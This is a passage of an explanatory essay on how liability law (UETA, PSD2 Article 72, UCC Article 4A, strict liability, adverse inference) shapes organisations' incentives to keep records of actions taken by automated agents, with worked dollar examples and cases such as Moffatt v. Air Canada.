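| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

A majority answers yes to each of the three questions, so the company pays, although every director would have refused. Even with a perfect record of the votes, an investigator could not name anyone who wanted the payment. The company made the choice through its voting procedure, and it could have adopted a better procedure.

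Under some laws, courts can already judge a company by the combined conduct or knowledge of its employees. Australia's federal Criminal Code allows a court to find a company negligent by adding together what different employees did, even if no single employee was negligent. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, and an appeals court accepted that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. Without such a rule, a company could protect itself by making sure that no employee knew enough to be guilty.

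The main objection to holding an organisation responsible is that the punishment falls on other people. Australian taxpayers funded the Robodebt settlements, and a corporate fine costs shareholders, who may have known nothing. The officials or managers involved may have moved to better jobs. So organisational responsibility works well for compensating victims and correcting a process, but gives individuals a weaker reason to be careful. It works best alongside personal responsibility, with the organisation paying promptly while individual fault is investigated more slowly.

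### What a missing record is worth

Courts often have to decide a case before anyone finds out what happened, and the rule they use affects whether companies keep records at all. Suppose a company's agent takes $48,000 from a customer, and the customer says that nobody authorised it. Let L be the $48,000, and let q be the chance that a full record would prove the customer right. If q is 25%, the company can expect to pay these amounts per dispute:

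| Rule | Without a record | With a full record | Gain from keeping one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer must prove the payment was unauthorised | $0 | $12,000 | −$12,000 |
| The company must prove it was authorised | $48,000 | $12,000 | $36,000 |
| The company pays in either case | $48,000 | $48,000 | $0 |
| The court infers the worst from a missing record half the time | $24,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |

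In the first row, the customer has no other evidence, so a record can only hurt the company, and a cynical manager would avoid making one. In the last row, if the court draws the inference with probability d, the gain is (d − q) × L, so the record benefits the company only if the court is more likely to draw the inference than the company is to be in the wrong.

These figures leave out the cost of storage and the other uses of a record, such as finding faults, defending staff or recovering money from a software supplier. They also depend on the assumption that every record is conclusive. But they explain why legal rules that look equally tough on companies can affect record-keeping quite differently.

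### Binding the person who uses the agent

US contract law generally does not require a human to approve each automated deal. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that nearly every state has adopted, provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. According to the Act's official commentary, the intention needed to form a contract comes from programming and using the machine.

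If the purchasing agent orders $48,000 of steel, the company therefore can't escape the contract merely because nobody read the order. The seller still has to show that the order was the company's. Under Section 9 of the Act, an electronic record is a person's if it was that person's act, which can be proved in any manner, including by evidence that a security procedure worked. If an outsider had hijacked the agent, the company could still argue that the order was not its act.

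A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded about C$650 in damages.

This approach gives sellers a good reason to keep evidence of whose agent they dealt with. The agent's user has a strong reason to limit what the agent can buy, but much less reason to record who approved a purchase, because the user is bound either way. The Act also encourages one kind of check. Under section 10, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent can sometimes undo the transaction if the agent offered no chance to correct the mistake. A company can remove that risk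 by adding a confirmation page.

Section 14 would not help with the Philadelphia tip, which was not a contract.

### Making the bank prove it

European payment law puts the burden of proof on the organisation best placed to keep records. Under Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015), if a customer denies authorising a payment, the provider must prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and suffered no technical failure. Even that may not be enough, because proof that somebody used the customer's card or login does not necessarily show that the customer authorised the payment.

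Suppose Ana lives in the EU and asked an agent to buy concert tickets, but denies approving the purchase. Her bank cannot win the dispute just by producing a log that shows the agent used a valid credential. A mandate signed on her own phone would be much better evidence. If the bank cannot prove its case, it must generally refund her, so it has a financial reason to obtain and keep the mandate. Ana needs to keep only her bank statements.

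However, the rule's protection depends on what counts as consent. The Directive lets customers and providers agree on how a customer gives consent. A bank could write terms under which an agent's signature counts as Ana's consent, and the dispute would then be about whether she had validly accepted those terms.

Businesses can also waive the protection of Article 72, so a company that lost $48,000 might not have it. US law is even harsher on business customers. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank that followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can usually treat a payment order as the customer's, even if nobody authorised it. The customer can avoid the loss by proving that the order did not come from its own staff or from someone who gained access through a source it controlled. That would be very difficult to prove if the company's own purchasing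 agent sent the order. The company therefore has a reason to keep careful access logs, and the bank has a reason to document its procedure.

The EU is replacing the Directive's rules with a Payment Services Regulation. Article 55 of the European Commission's 2023 proposal keeps the burden of proof on the provider. The Parliament and member states reached a provisional agreement on the Regulation in November 2025.

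### Paying without fault

Strict liability makes a company pay for certain harms even if it took every reasonable precaution. Victims do not have to find a careless employee, which makes the rule attractive for systems whose decisions are hard to trace. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that strict liability also gives a company a reason to do risky things less often, because it pays for every accident, while a company liable only for carelessness has little reason to cut back. Such a rule would have encouraged Anthropic to ask whether the model in its test needed live websites at all.

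Strict liability gives a company little incentive to record who authorised an action, because proof that a director approved it would not excuse the company. Records still help the company prevent the next accident and recover money from whoever supplied a faulty part.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024) gives manufacturers a stronger incentive to keep logs. It covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must normally prove that the product was defective, but if the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes a defect unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Good logs can therefore help a manufacturer defend itself.

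The Directive protects individuals against injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It would not cover a company's $48,000 loss from a mistaken payment, and it would cover a false police tip only if the tip led to one of these harms.

### Inferring the worst from a missing record

Courts have drawn conclusions from missing evidence for centuries. In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not return them. Nobody could then say what they were worth. The goldsmith had caused this uncertainty, so the judge told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

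Modern US federal courts are more cautious about electronic records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable only if the party that lost it intended to deprive the other side of it. If the loss was merely careless, the judge can take steps to repair the damage but cannot give that instruction. The limit is meant to stop companies from storing everything forever for fear of being penalised for a loss.

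The rule also applies only to information that a party should have kept because it was in litigation or could expect to be. If the company's log never had a field for the approver, no record was lost, so a court cannot draw an inference under Rule 37(e). The company therefore faces no penalty under this rule, although it could face a severe one if it had recorded approvals and deleted them after being sued. A legislature can close this gap only by requiring the record in advance or by putting the burden of proof on the company, as Article 72 does.

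Adverse inference also works poorly against a company that knows it is in the wrong. For that company q is 100%, so the gain from keeping the record, (d − q) × L, is never positive. Without the record, the worst the company faces is that the court assumes what the record would have proved, and the court might not. Deterring deliberate destruction therefore requires a further penalty, such as a fine or a criminal charge, on top of the original $48,000.
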